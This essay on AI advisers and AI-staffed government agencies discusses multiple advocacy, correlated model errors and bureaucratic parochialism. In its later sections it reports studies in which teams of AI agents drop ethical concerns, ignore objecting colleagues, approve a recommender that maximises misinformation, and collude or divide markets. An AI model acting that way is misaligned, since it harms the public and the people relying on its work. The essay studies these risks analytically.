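
Executive agencies also struggle to maintain technical expertise. In early 2025 private employers' job advertisements were about four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. That March the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies. In December it announced a Tech Force to bring about 1,000 technologists into government, mostly for two-year terms. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about newcomers suggests that many of these recruits will leave soon after learning how their agency works. In Britain, a parliamentary committee reported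 in March 2025 that about half of the civil service's advertised digital and data jobs had gone unfilled the year before.

Governments are adopting AI anyway. American civilian agencies reported more than twice as many uses of it in 2024 as in 2023, and the Pentagon has since given its staff commercial chatbots. These developments give officials access to AI, but Xavier (2026), reviewing recent research in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that agencies benefit only when they also change their routines, structures and governance. Xavier presents no new data, but the argument fits the Pascal example, because an official who doesn't know what a good forecast looks like has little use for a tool that makes one.

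### Can an AI's explanations replace expertise?

Cohen and Levinthal's theory contains the best argument that organizations can use outside advice without in-house expertise. They expected learning to be easier when the knowledge is simple and fits the organization's needs. In the extreme case, where people can use outside knowledge without any special expertise, a firm's own research would add nothing to its absorptive capacity.

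A superhuman adviser could come close to that case. It would tell the health secretary at once that 40% is normal and, without being asked, that one unknown sequence has doubled in each of the past three weeks. It could explain this in a sentence, then a graph, then as much microbiology as she wanted, while explaining it differently to a hospital manager and a government lawyer. Human gatekeepers can't do that, and OTA, with 190 employees, had too few people to tutor 535 legislators.

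Studies of much weaker AI have had mixed results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support workers who received suggestions from an AI. Novices solved about a third more problems per hour, while the most experienced workers gained little. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI mentor, with almost no effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did better with the mentor, and those who had been struggling did worse. The support workers had a defined job and got their questions from customers, whereas the business owners had to decide for themselves what to ask and which suggestions to follow.

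Ministers are more like the business owners. An honest superhuman adviser would give a minister far better suggestions than the Kenyan owners received, and would raise questions she hadn't thought of. But it can do so only if it knows what she is deciding. A minister who knows nothing about disease monitoring might agree to close a regional laboratory to save money and never mention it to the adviser, because she doesn't see the connection.

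Somebody also has to notice when an answer doesn't fit the facts. Suppose a sampling machine at a sewage works draws from the wrong pipe after a repair. The AI adviser would reason correctly from the data it receives, but it might or might not spot the fault from an odd pattern in them. An inspector could also see the fault on the next visit, but only if they understood what the samples were for.

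Acting on the answer also takes trained people, including doctors who know what to look for. The adviser could guide beginners through each step, but an improvised team can do very badly under pressure, as the CDC's borrowed staff did in January 2020.

A ministry with a superhuman adviser could therefore probably manage with fewer scientists whose job is to answer questions, but it would still need some who know its sewage works and can run its laboratories. If it dismissed them because the adviser explains things so well, it could fall into the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described, since nobody left would notice what was missing. Keeping a few microbiologists to visit the works and check the adviser's data would cost very little. They would also be easy to cut, because ministers' routine work would not require their approval.

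## Designing the advisory process: multiple advocacy

A finance minister can argue in cabinet for spending less on microbiologists, and there may be nobody in the room to argue against it. Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, looked for a way to prevent such one-sided discussions after studying how American presidents had decided whether to enter or escalate conflicts abroad. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed that advisers with rival views argue in front of the leader before the leader decides, while a neutral manager keeps the argument fair. He called this system multiple advocacy and the manager its custodian.

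### The custodian's job

Officials already argue with one another, as Model III predicts, but the best-connected department can win whatever the merits of its case. George wanted to keep this disagreement but make it more balanced. From his cases he identified nine ways that advice to a president could go wrong. Sometimes nobody argued for an unpopular option, or the only people who had checked a plan's assumptions were those who wanted it adopted. The custodian watches for such problems and corrects them before the leader decides, for example by inviting an outsider to argue for a missing option.

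Multiple advocacy works only if no advocate has far better information, staff or access to the leader than the others. The leader also has to take part, and there has to be enough time for a real exchange. George admitted that an international crisis strains the system just when a leader most needs it.

He gave the custodian's job to the president's national security adviser, who was not to recommend policies, defend them in public, look after the president's political standing or carry out decisions as well. Mixing these roles invites suspicion. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Johnson, intervened in a dispute over a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. In some accounts he was protecting the president's freedom to choose, while in others he had opposed the fleet all along and had waited for the right moment to act.

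Multiple advocacy differs from devil's advocacy, in which a leader assigns someone to argue against the group's view whether or not they believe the argument. Because everyone knows it is a role, they can listen politely and carry on. George cited former White House aide James Thomson's account of how Johnson's officials had tamed their devil's advocates on Vietnam. Under Secretary of State George Ball kept arguing against escalation, and his colleagues came to treat this as his role. Vice President Hubert Humphrey, whose objections nobody had assigned, reportedly tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965 and was then shut out of the important discussions for months. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a researcher argues that sincere dissent makes the majority think more widely even when the dissenter is wrong, and that people prefer devil's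 advocacy because it avoids conflict.

A centralized staff filters disagreement. It collects the departments' views, does its own analysis and gives the leader the options it thinks worth considering. This saves time and keeps out self-serving proposals, but staff who favour one option can place it between two that nobody would choose. Several writers complained of such "straw man" options in papers for the National Security Council. A superhuman adviser that read everything and sent the prime minister one recommendation would be an extreme case of a centralized staff.

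### Vietnam in 1954 and 1965

*How Presidents Test Reality* (Burke and Greenstein, 1989) uses declassified records and interviews to compare how two presidents took advice on whether to intervene in Vietnam. In 1954 communist forces had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed American air strikes, while General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the Army, strongly opposed intervention. Eisenhower stayed out. In 1965 South Vietnam's government was close to collapse, and Johnson sent American troops.

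*Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner 2005) summarises Burke and Greenstein's contrast between Eisenhower and Johnson. Eisenhower brought together officials with conflicting views because he thought he could decide wisely if he could "listen to them debate." Johnson narrowed his options, and McCone, then head of the CIA, recorded that the president "wanted no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering." Burke and Greenstein concluded that this discouraged open exchange, though it did not end all disagreement. As Schieffer observes in *Advice and dissent*, they judged the quality of the advice and did not ask whether either president had decided correctly.

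Logevall (2004), in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*, gives a reason to doubt that a better advisory process would have changed much in 1965. Senior officials privately knew that the odds were poor. In June, McNamara told a British politician that nobody at the centre of policy talked about winning. Many intelligence officials were sceptical, and the most respected Democrats in Congress opposed escalation. The meetings of July 1965 lasted several days and seemed wide-ranging, but Logevall thinks they had "the character of a charade" because Johnson had already made up his mind. If so, the process was closed partly because of his decision.

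The 1954 debate had a different weakness. George called information and analysis throughout the government remarkably poor, and Ridgway's detailed study seems to have reached the White House after Eisenhower had decided. A superhuman adviser could have supplied the missing analysis within a day, whereas in 1965 it would mostly have told Johnson things he had already heard.

Two presidencies are too few to show whether the system works in general. George returned to the question thirty years later with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved decisions and uncovered avoidable errors, but that presidents had applied it so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate. They also found that devil's advocacy had helped somewhat but was hard to do properly.

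### What an open debate costs

Debate takes time, and each additional participant adds another person who might talk to a newspaper. A health official who lost the argument over wastewater could leak the proposal and describe it as a plan for the state to inspect people's toilets. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, Mintz and Wayne list leaks, confusion and conflict among the symptoms of a group whose members' views are too far apart. The *Preface for The Polythink Syndrome* adds paralysis, as each member pushes for a different policy.

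George offered a partial answer to paralysis, drawing on an experiment in which Joseph Bower gave investment decisions to 58 three-person committees of business students. Conflicting aims could help a committee analyse its problem but made it less likely to agree. Bower's committees had to decide by majority or unanimity, and George suggested that a leader with the final word could keep the benefit of conflict while avoiding deadlock.

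Advocates may also defend only their departments. The cabinet would then hear about laboratory budgets and inspectors' hours, but nobody would speak for the future patients of a disease that doesn't exist yet. Advisers may instead agree with one another. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens studied four issues from the first two years of the Carter administration, which came close to George's system, and found that the system didn't produce several options when Carter's advisers broadly agreed.

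Some leaders dislike watching their colleagues fight. The political scientist David Mitchell argues that presidents choose advisory systems to suit how they handle conflict, information and control, whereas George's proposal would require them to adapt to a system that may not suit them.

Destler (1972), in a *Comment* published alongside George's paper, objected that George had carefully defined the custodian's role without explaining where its power would come from. George's example, Eisenhower's aide Robert Cutler, seems to have had far less influence than the role required. Destler also quoted Kennedy's aide Sorensen on why an open debate is never purely about arguments. A president who chooses between two pieces of advice also chooses between two advisers, so he is slow to overrule a cabinet member whose prestige is at stake. He also listens more to the person who must carry out the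 decision than to a "mere kibitzer" who offers opinions from the side.

Debate can be worth these drawbacks even when the prime minister already has the right answer, because it can also help get the decision carried out. George mentions the work of Victor Vroom and Philip Yetton, who judged a decision partly by whether the subordinates who must execute it accept it. If the environment minister objects in cabinet that his inspectors are overworked, the prime minister can deal with that before the order goes out, instead of finding out when no samples arrive.

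### An AI aide for every advocate

It is difficult to give human advocates equal resources, because a defence ministry can put fifty analysts on a question for which a small department has two. If every minister had superhuman aides, the difference in analysis and information would nearly disappear. Like advisers from rival agencies, the aides could agree about the facts and still serve ministers who wanted different things. They would do little to equalise access to the prime minister. The defence minister might still travel with the prime minister every week while the environment minister waited a month for an appointment.

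If all the aides ran on the same AI model, though, every minister might argue from the same mistake. George cited John von Neumann's demonstration that redundancy can make a system more reliable than any of its parts, but that works only if the parts don't all fail together. Suppose each of three aides overlooks a serious flaw in 5% of plans. If their errors are independent, all three miss the flaw in one plan in 8,000. If four-fifths of each aide's errors come from a shared weakness, all three miss the flaw in about one plan in 25, and adding more aides of the same kind hardly helps.

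Today's models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors, which is discouraging for multiple advocacy if that trend continues up to superhuman advisers.

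A vote among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98%, so the correct answer was outvoted on about 14% of questions. George's system would give the outvoted models a chance to argue for it.

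*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed the same six of 46 difficult science questions. The overlap in their wrong answers was not statistically significant with so few questions, but the paper warns against treating agreement between models from different companies as evidence that they are right.

A custodian could test for shared errors before handing out the aides. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a simple measure for two models:

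shared error = cases where both give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one is wrong

If at least one of two aides is wrong on 100 test questions, and both give the same wrong answer on 60 of those, their rate of shared errors is 0.6. The custodian would want a pair with a much lower rate.

A leader may judge claims more accurately after hearing two AIs debate than after hearing from one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue opposite sides of claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges weren't experts in the subject, and about half started with a mistaken general belief about it. They picked the true claim 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterwards. When a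 single copy argued for one answer, which was sometimes the false one, their accuracy didn't improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate over a single adviser when people judged claims about COVID-19, especially among those who already held mainstream views.

AI judges gained less from debate. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. When several copies of one AI model discussed a verdict, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did. The reverse was true for panels of different models.

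These results suggest that multiple advocacy can still work when the advocates share a model, as long as somebody instructs the copies to disagree. But the researchers knew the truth and always gave one debater the true side, which no government can guarantee. Neither side will raise a flaw that no copy notices. The human judges were also still wrong two times in five, so a prime minister with a proven adviser would usually do better to follow its recommendation than to judge a debate about it. The debate would be more useful for learning what the adviser had not been told and what each minister would need in order to cooperate.

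People with their own sources of information therefore still matter, even if they are biased. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) analyses a leader choosing between an adviser who shares the leader's aims but whose information overlaps with the leader's own, and a more biased adviser with independent information. Neither is always the better choice. An environment minister whose inspectors have seen the broken pipe may tell the leader more than a fourth copy of the AI would, even if he wants to protect his budget.

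### An AI at the table or in charge of it

The AI could instead join the debate as one more advocate. It would have no department to protect, so it could argue for a plan on its merits, but it would also be what Sorensen called a kibitzer, because it would not have to run the programme afterwards. If the AI supports a plan that the health minister doubts, the prime minister still has to work with that minister after the meeting. If the prime minister trusts the AI completely, the other ministers may stop arguing, and the cabinet would lose the objections it met to hear. Letting the AI speak last might help, provided that ministers don't spend the meeting guessing what it will say.

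An AI system would have advantages over any official as custodian. It could check every paper for assumptions that only a plan's supporters had examined, notice when a minister had not received the figures, and do this for a hundred decisions at once. Destler's objection would still apply, because only the leader could make a minister answer the system's questions.

A superhuman custodian's neutrality would be harder to protect than Cutler's. Most of Eisenhower's custodians were not experts in foreign policy, which made it easier for them to stay out of the argument. The AI would usually have a preferred option, and ministers would wonder whether it had chosen speakers to favor that option. The government could use one system to advise and another to manage the debate, but if both ran on the same model, their preferences would probably match. It would help to share the custodian's reasons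 for inviting or excluding each speaker, at least with everyone in the room.

### Options that nobody sponsors

Some correct recommendations would have no advocate. In Destler's account, which George repeats, only the Army wanted American biological weapons in the 1960s, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage of recommending a change, so the question never reached the president. Destler thought Nixon's system of ordering studies from across the government played an important part in the 1969 decision to renounce the weapons. This is one argument for a strong central staff, which could put a question on the agenda when every department preferred to leave it alone.

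George would have had the custodian recruit somebody to make the missing case. In the wastewater debate, that might be a retired chief medical officer who supports looking for unknown organisms, given an AI aide and as much time as the ministers get. This commits the custodian only to giving the option a hearing. If nobody suitable can be found, the custodian could make the case itself. Moens concluded from the Carter years that a custodian can improve the process by joining the debate, as long as this does not become a habit. Pfiffner's neutral broker may also advise the president, if the broker presents everyone else's case fairly. An AI custodian could follow the same rule by saying openly that it was arguing for an option because nobody else would, and letting a person chair the debate while it did so.

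However, the retired medical officer would go home after the meeting, and a ministry would still have to run the programme. CIA staff kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory despite Nixon's order on biological weapons, which had the president's full authority and no powerful opponent. A Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies learned of this in 1975.

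## Whether agencies staffed by AI would keep their parochialism

An AI system running the CIA's laboratory would probably have destroyed the shellfish toxin on the day Nixon's order arrived, because it would have had no years of work invested in the poison and no unit to defend. If AI did the work of government as well as advising its leaders, much of the resistance to good advice might disappear along with the people who put it up. Parochialism, the habit of judging national questions by the interests and outlook of one's own agency, looks like the most human part of that resistance. But some parochialism comes from the way governments divide up their work, and AI staff would inherit that division.

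### Where parochialism comes from

Allison traced parochialism to the division of labour, since an organization responsible for a narrow set of problems tends to see everything in terms of those problems. He listed factors that strengthen this tendency, including whom the organization recruits, pressure from close colleagues, what it rewards and the selected information that reaches it. AI staffing would weaken some of these much more than others.

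People who care about patients join a health ministry, and people who care about rivers join an environment ministry. AI staff wouldn't sort themselves this way, because both ministries might license the same model from one of a few large companies. Both could then take on that company's outlook. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) warn in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI systems may favour their providers' interests, and that a provider could go bankrupt or drop a product that a government depends on. Alignment would remove the bias, but the government could still lose the product.

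New officials learn an agency's outlook from older ones, and AI could learn it too. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AI agents to pick up an agency's unwritten knowledge by working alongside its people. The agents would need that knowledge to be useful, but an AI that learned from thirty years of health ministry files that never mention sewers would also learn to treat sewers as somebody else's job. A superhuman system could recognise that the ministry ignored sewers out of habit and not for a good reason, but whether it acted on this would depend on its instructions.

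Career motives should weaken most. Schmitz and Bryson explain that governments control officials largely through promotion, pay and the threat of punishment. Officials accept limits on their freedom in return for secure jobs and little personal blame. An AI has no rank or pension to lose, so it has no reason of its own to favour the work that promotion boards reward.

Separate information would remain for as long as each ministry kept its own data, and so would the ministry's legal mandate and budget. The wastewater case shows how much the mandate alone can do. With the costs and values from the two ministers' bargain, sampling would leave the environment ministry £3 million worse off and the health ministry £6 million better off. If the health ministry offers no payment, the environment ministry's AI staff would join only if

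−3 + w × 6 > 0

where w is the weight that their instructions give to a pound gained by another ministry. They would refuse whenever w was below one half. No member of this staff fears for its job or dislikes health officials.

AI staff might even follow a mandate more strictly than people do. Bullock and colleagues note that in 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, whom the police often let off. A human inspector might fill an extra bottle as a favour to a friend in the health ministry, but an AI ordered to spend money only as the budget law allows would have to refuse.

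### The argument that AI staff would end it

The optimistic argument has three premises. The first is that AI staff have no careers to protect, so they wouldn't hide bad news or defend a useless unit. The second is that they share information freely. Bullock and colleagues imagine a single AI system that sends out copies of itself to do an agency's work and passes information among them, and they hope that agents in different institutions would also bargain and share data more easily. The third is that AI staff carry out the leader's decisions faithfully. If all three were true, a government would behave much like the single rational actor of Allison's Model I, and a superhuman adviser's recommendation would be carried out almost at once.

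The first premise is the most secure, but it covers only the machines. Ministers, agency heads and committee chairs would still have careers to protect. Schmitz and Bryson also want a human to answer for everything an AI does in government, because democratic control depends on being able to trace responsibility to somebody. They call arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks" and think good design can avoid them. But a person who answers for the work of a thousand AI agents can be blamed for a great deal, and fear of that blame would give them the same reason as the officials in Pahlka's examples to insist on every possible precaution.

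Even copies of the same model would need permission to share information freely. Secrecy laws would still bind the NSA's AI staff, and the law protects tax and medical records for good reasons too.

Dividing information among agents does harm even when none of them has a career at stake. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), language models played the Beer Distribution Game, a management teaching exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order stock from the next and wait for deliveries. Each agent tried to minimise its own costs over 20 rounds. The agents knew how customers' demand varied, yet small changes in it led to large swings in orders further up the chain, as they do when people play. The paper reports increases in order variance of between 74% and 82%. Models designed for longer reasoning had lower costs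 but amplified the swings about as much.

When the agents could see stock levels and unfilled orders at the other stages, average order variance fell by between 31% and 56%. This supports the optimists' view that sharing information would help, though someone first had to give the agents access. A fixed ordering rule that followed recent demand produced no significant amplification, so a chain of separate offices doesn't have to amplify swings in orders. A superhuman agent would probably spot the danger at once, but it still couldn't see a warehouse's stock without permission to read its records.

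### Faithful to which instruction?

The third premise is that a leader's purpose survives while AI agents divide up the work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, tested something close to this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They compared one Claude model working alone with a team of copies that had different roles and a common goal. Ten of the 12 tasks were requests for business advice, in situations based on cases where American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were to build a news recommender from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more readers, and to write a policy for treating suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a tight budget.

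With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which Shen and colleagues judged mainly by Anthropic's published principles for the model. People who rated 74 of the business proposals without knowing where they came from also judged the teams less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The transcripts suggest why. A manager agent split up the job, and agents given narrow tasks, such as financial projections, left out any concern that was not in their instructions. Some agents with broader roles objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had built a balanced recommender approved a colleague's version that maximised misinformation. The health ministry similarly lost sight of the adviser's purpose when it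 turned a search for unknown organisms into tests for six familiar diseases.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. They fitted an equation of this form for each setting:

score = β₁ × team + β₂ × newer model + β₃ × (team × newer model)

"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer model" is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one. β₁ is therefore the effect of using a team instead of a single agent when both use the older model, and β₁ + β₃ is the effect when both use the newer one.

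| Setting | Effect of a team on ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Effect of a team on ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The newer model nearly closed the gap in two settings but left it unchanged in the third. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, though one scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format. Dividing work can therefore make AI agents lose sight of a shared purpose, but it doesn't always. Better models may mostly avoid the problem, and superhuman, aligned staff should do better still.

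Alignment doesn't settle whom the staff should obey when their instructions conflict, though. Suppose a prime minister wants sewage sampled, but the environment ministry's budget law reserves its money for cleaning rivers. A faithful AI official would have to report the conflict and wait, as an honest human official would.

### Orders that officials should refuse

Complete obedience would also be dangerous. In September 1972 John Dean, Nixon's White House lawyer, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the IRS, a list of several hundred staff and donors of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. Staff who carried out every White House request would have destroyed the toxin, but would also have investigated McGovern's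 staff and donors.

Schmitz and Bryson defend this kind of friction. In their view, a civil service has two purposes, carrying out the law and stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that stewardship depends on officials having different moral outlooks, because some will question an instruction that others accept. They fear that widespread use of AI could leave governments less able to resist extreme policies, even lawful ones.

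Suppose an improper order has to pass through 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing it or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all react alike, so if that model has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one copy refuses is also about 10%. But if its designers can make it refuse 99% of improper orders, it would protect the public better than the officials would.

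In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argued for building in such refusals. He warned that AI could replace the people who might decline to join a coup. He wanted AI soldiers and police to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist illegal reprogramming. He suggested that rival parties inspect the systems together and that a large majority approve the systems' rules. A rule against using tax investigations for political revenge would have protected McGovern's donors without protecting the toxin.

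It is harder to write rules for orders that are lawful but rash. In Peterson's formal model, stricter records and standard procedures deter open abuse at first, but further standardisation can raise the risk because a later government can see more clearly what will pass review. The model also suggests that governments would find such systems hard to unwind, though it is not backed by field data. Human resistance is a crude safeguard too, since the independence that let Walters put the list in his safe also let CIA staff keep the poison in their laboratory.

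### What simulated officials can show

Researchers have had language models play officials and legislators for several years. *MiniFed* (2024) simulated the Federal Reserve's May 2018 meeting on interest rates, and the prompt told the model playing Chairman Jerome Powell that he favoured gradual increases. In *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024), the agent playing Marco Rubio pressed for urgent military aid to Ukraine, and the one playing Ron Wyden asked for more oversight of the money, though the models may simply have known the senators' reputations. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (2025) assigned one agent to lobby for meat production on behalf of farmers. The differences between these agents come largely from their designers or training data, so they reveal little about how an office shapes the person who holds it.

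*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) had a single model choose actions for each of five governments from a fixed list. This set-up assumes Model I, so it includes no agencies that could bargain with one another.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) concluded that language models imitate people more reliably in roles that call for a direct response to costs and rewards than in roles that require filtering or interpreting what others tell them. Bureaucratic politics needs these interpretive skills, and officials spend much of their day using them. The models can also reproduce a human result for the wrong reason, so researchers should check each role separately.

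These weaknesses matter most for predicting what human agencies would do. An agency staffed by AI would run on written instructions, so the kind of prompt that makes a simulated central banker unconvincing would be part of its normal work. Experiments in which agents have competing goals are therefore more informative about AI staff. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes several in which agents with competing profit goals began to collude or divided a market between them. In another, only strict enforcement curbed the collusion. The AI staffs of two agencies might likewise divide territory in a way that suited both but left neither responsible for the sewers. But most of these experiments used two agents and fixed rules, and none of the agents had a legislature to lobby or a budget to defend for years.

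Formal job descriptions may not settle who does the work. In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026), a simulated software company had 11 kinds of worker. Agents running on weaker models gave a few kinds too much work, although the rules allowed them to spread it out.

Studies of real agencies cannot yet fill the gap, because AI seldom makes an agency's judgments. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed the Canadian government's public register of AI, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. About 86% of them serve the government's own staff, mainly to save time. The register has little information about how much freedom officials have to overrule a system, and Das and colleagues did not observe officials at work. Bullock and colleagues mention a more revealing trial, in which a tax department used AI to find fraudulent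 firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so.

### Who would own the new routines

When software takes over an agency's routines, discretion passes from front-line officials to the people who turn the law into code. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this shift using student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. In a street-level agency, officials meet citizens and use their judgement in each case. In a screen-level agency, officials still handle cases, but a computer structures their choices. In a system-level agency, the software decides nearly all cases, and the remaining staff mostly design it, manage it or answer questions from the public.

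With AI staff, an agency's parochialism would depend on the people who write the instructions, choose the training files and decide which databases the agents can read. This supports the optimists better than the argument that AI agents would obey faithfully. A human agency's parochialism is spread among thousands of employees, and a minister may need decades of promotions to change it. In an AI agency, part of it would be written in the agents' instructions. A prime minister who found that the environment ministry's agents ignore other ministries' gains could order w, the weight on those gains, changed from 0 to 1 the same afternoon.

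Ministers would then fight over that line. The legislative committee that pays for river inspections would object if the agents began spending inspectors' time on another ministry's programme. Setting w to 1 everywhere would also make every agent judge for the whole government, which would require reliable estimates of what the programme was worth to all the other ministries. Bullock and colleagues worry more about the opposite danger, that a few people at the centre could control the instructions for everybody.

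Agencies already struggle to say who is responsible for systems much simpler than superhuman AI. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed officials from six German agencies. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could often veto a project. They usually got involved at fixed moments, such as when a project used a new kind of data, and paid little attention after approving it. Several officials described relations with these units as adversarial, and some had cut back their own plans before asking for approval. Only one official knew of a body in their organization with formal authority over AI.

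Six volunteers from a course that Schmitz coordinated can't represent every government. But their complaints would apply more strongly to AI agents, which act all day and work across departments. Schmitz and colleagues recommend continuous oversight by the officials whose work the agents support, with some central coordination. Some interviewees had seen such cooperation work in steering groups that brought compliance experts into a project.

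Agents for the wastewater programme would need inspectors' schedules from the environment ministry, laboratory results from the health ministry and perhaps equipment from the defence ministry. If each ministry had a data protection officer and a security unit with a veto, any of six offices could stop the agents before they booked a visit. If all six agreed, an agent could take the laboratory's call at any hour, but the ministries would still have to decide who could authorise it to warn hospitals.
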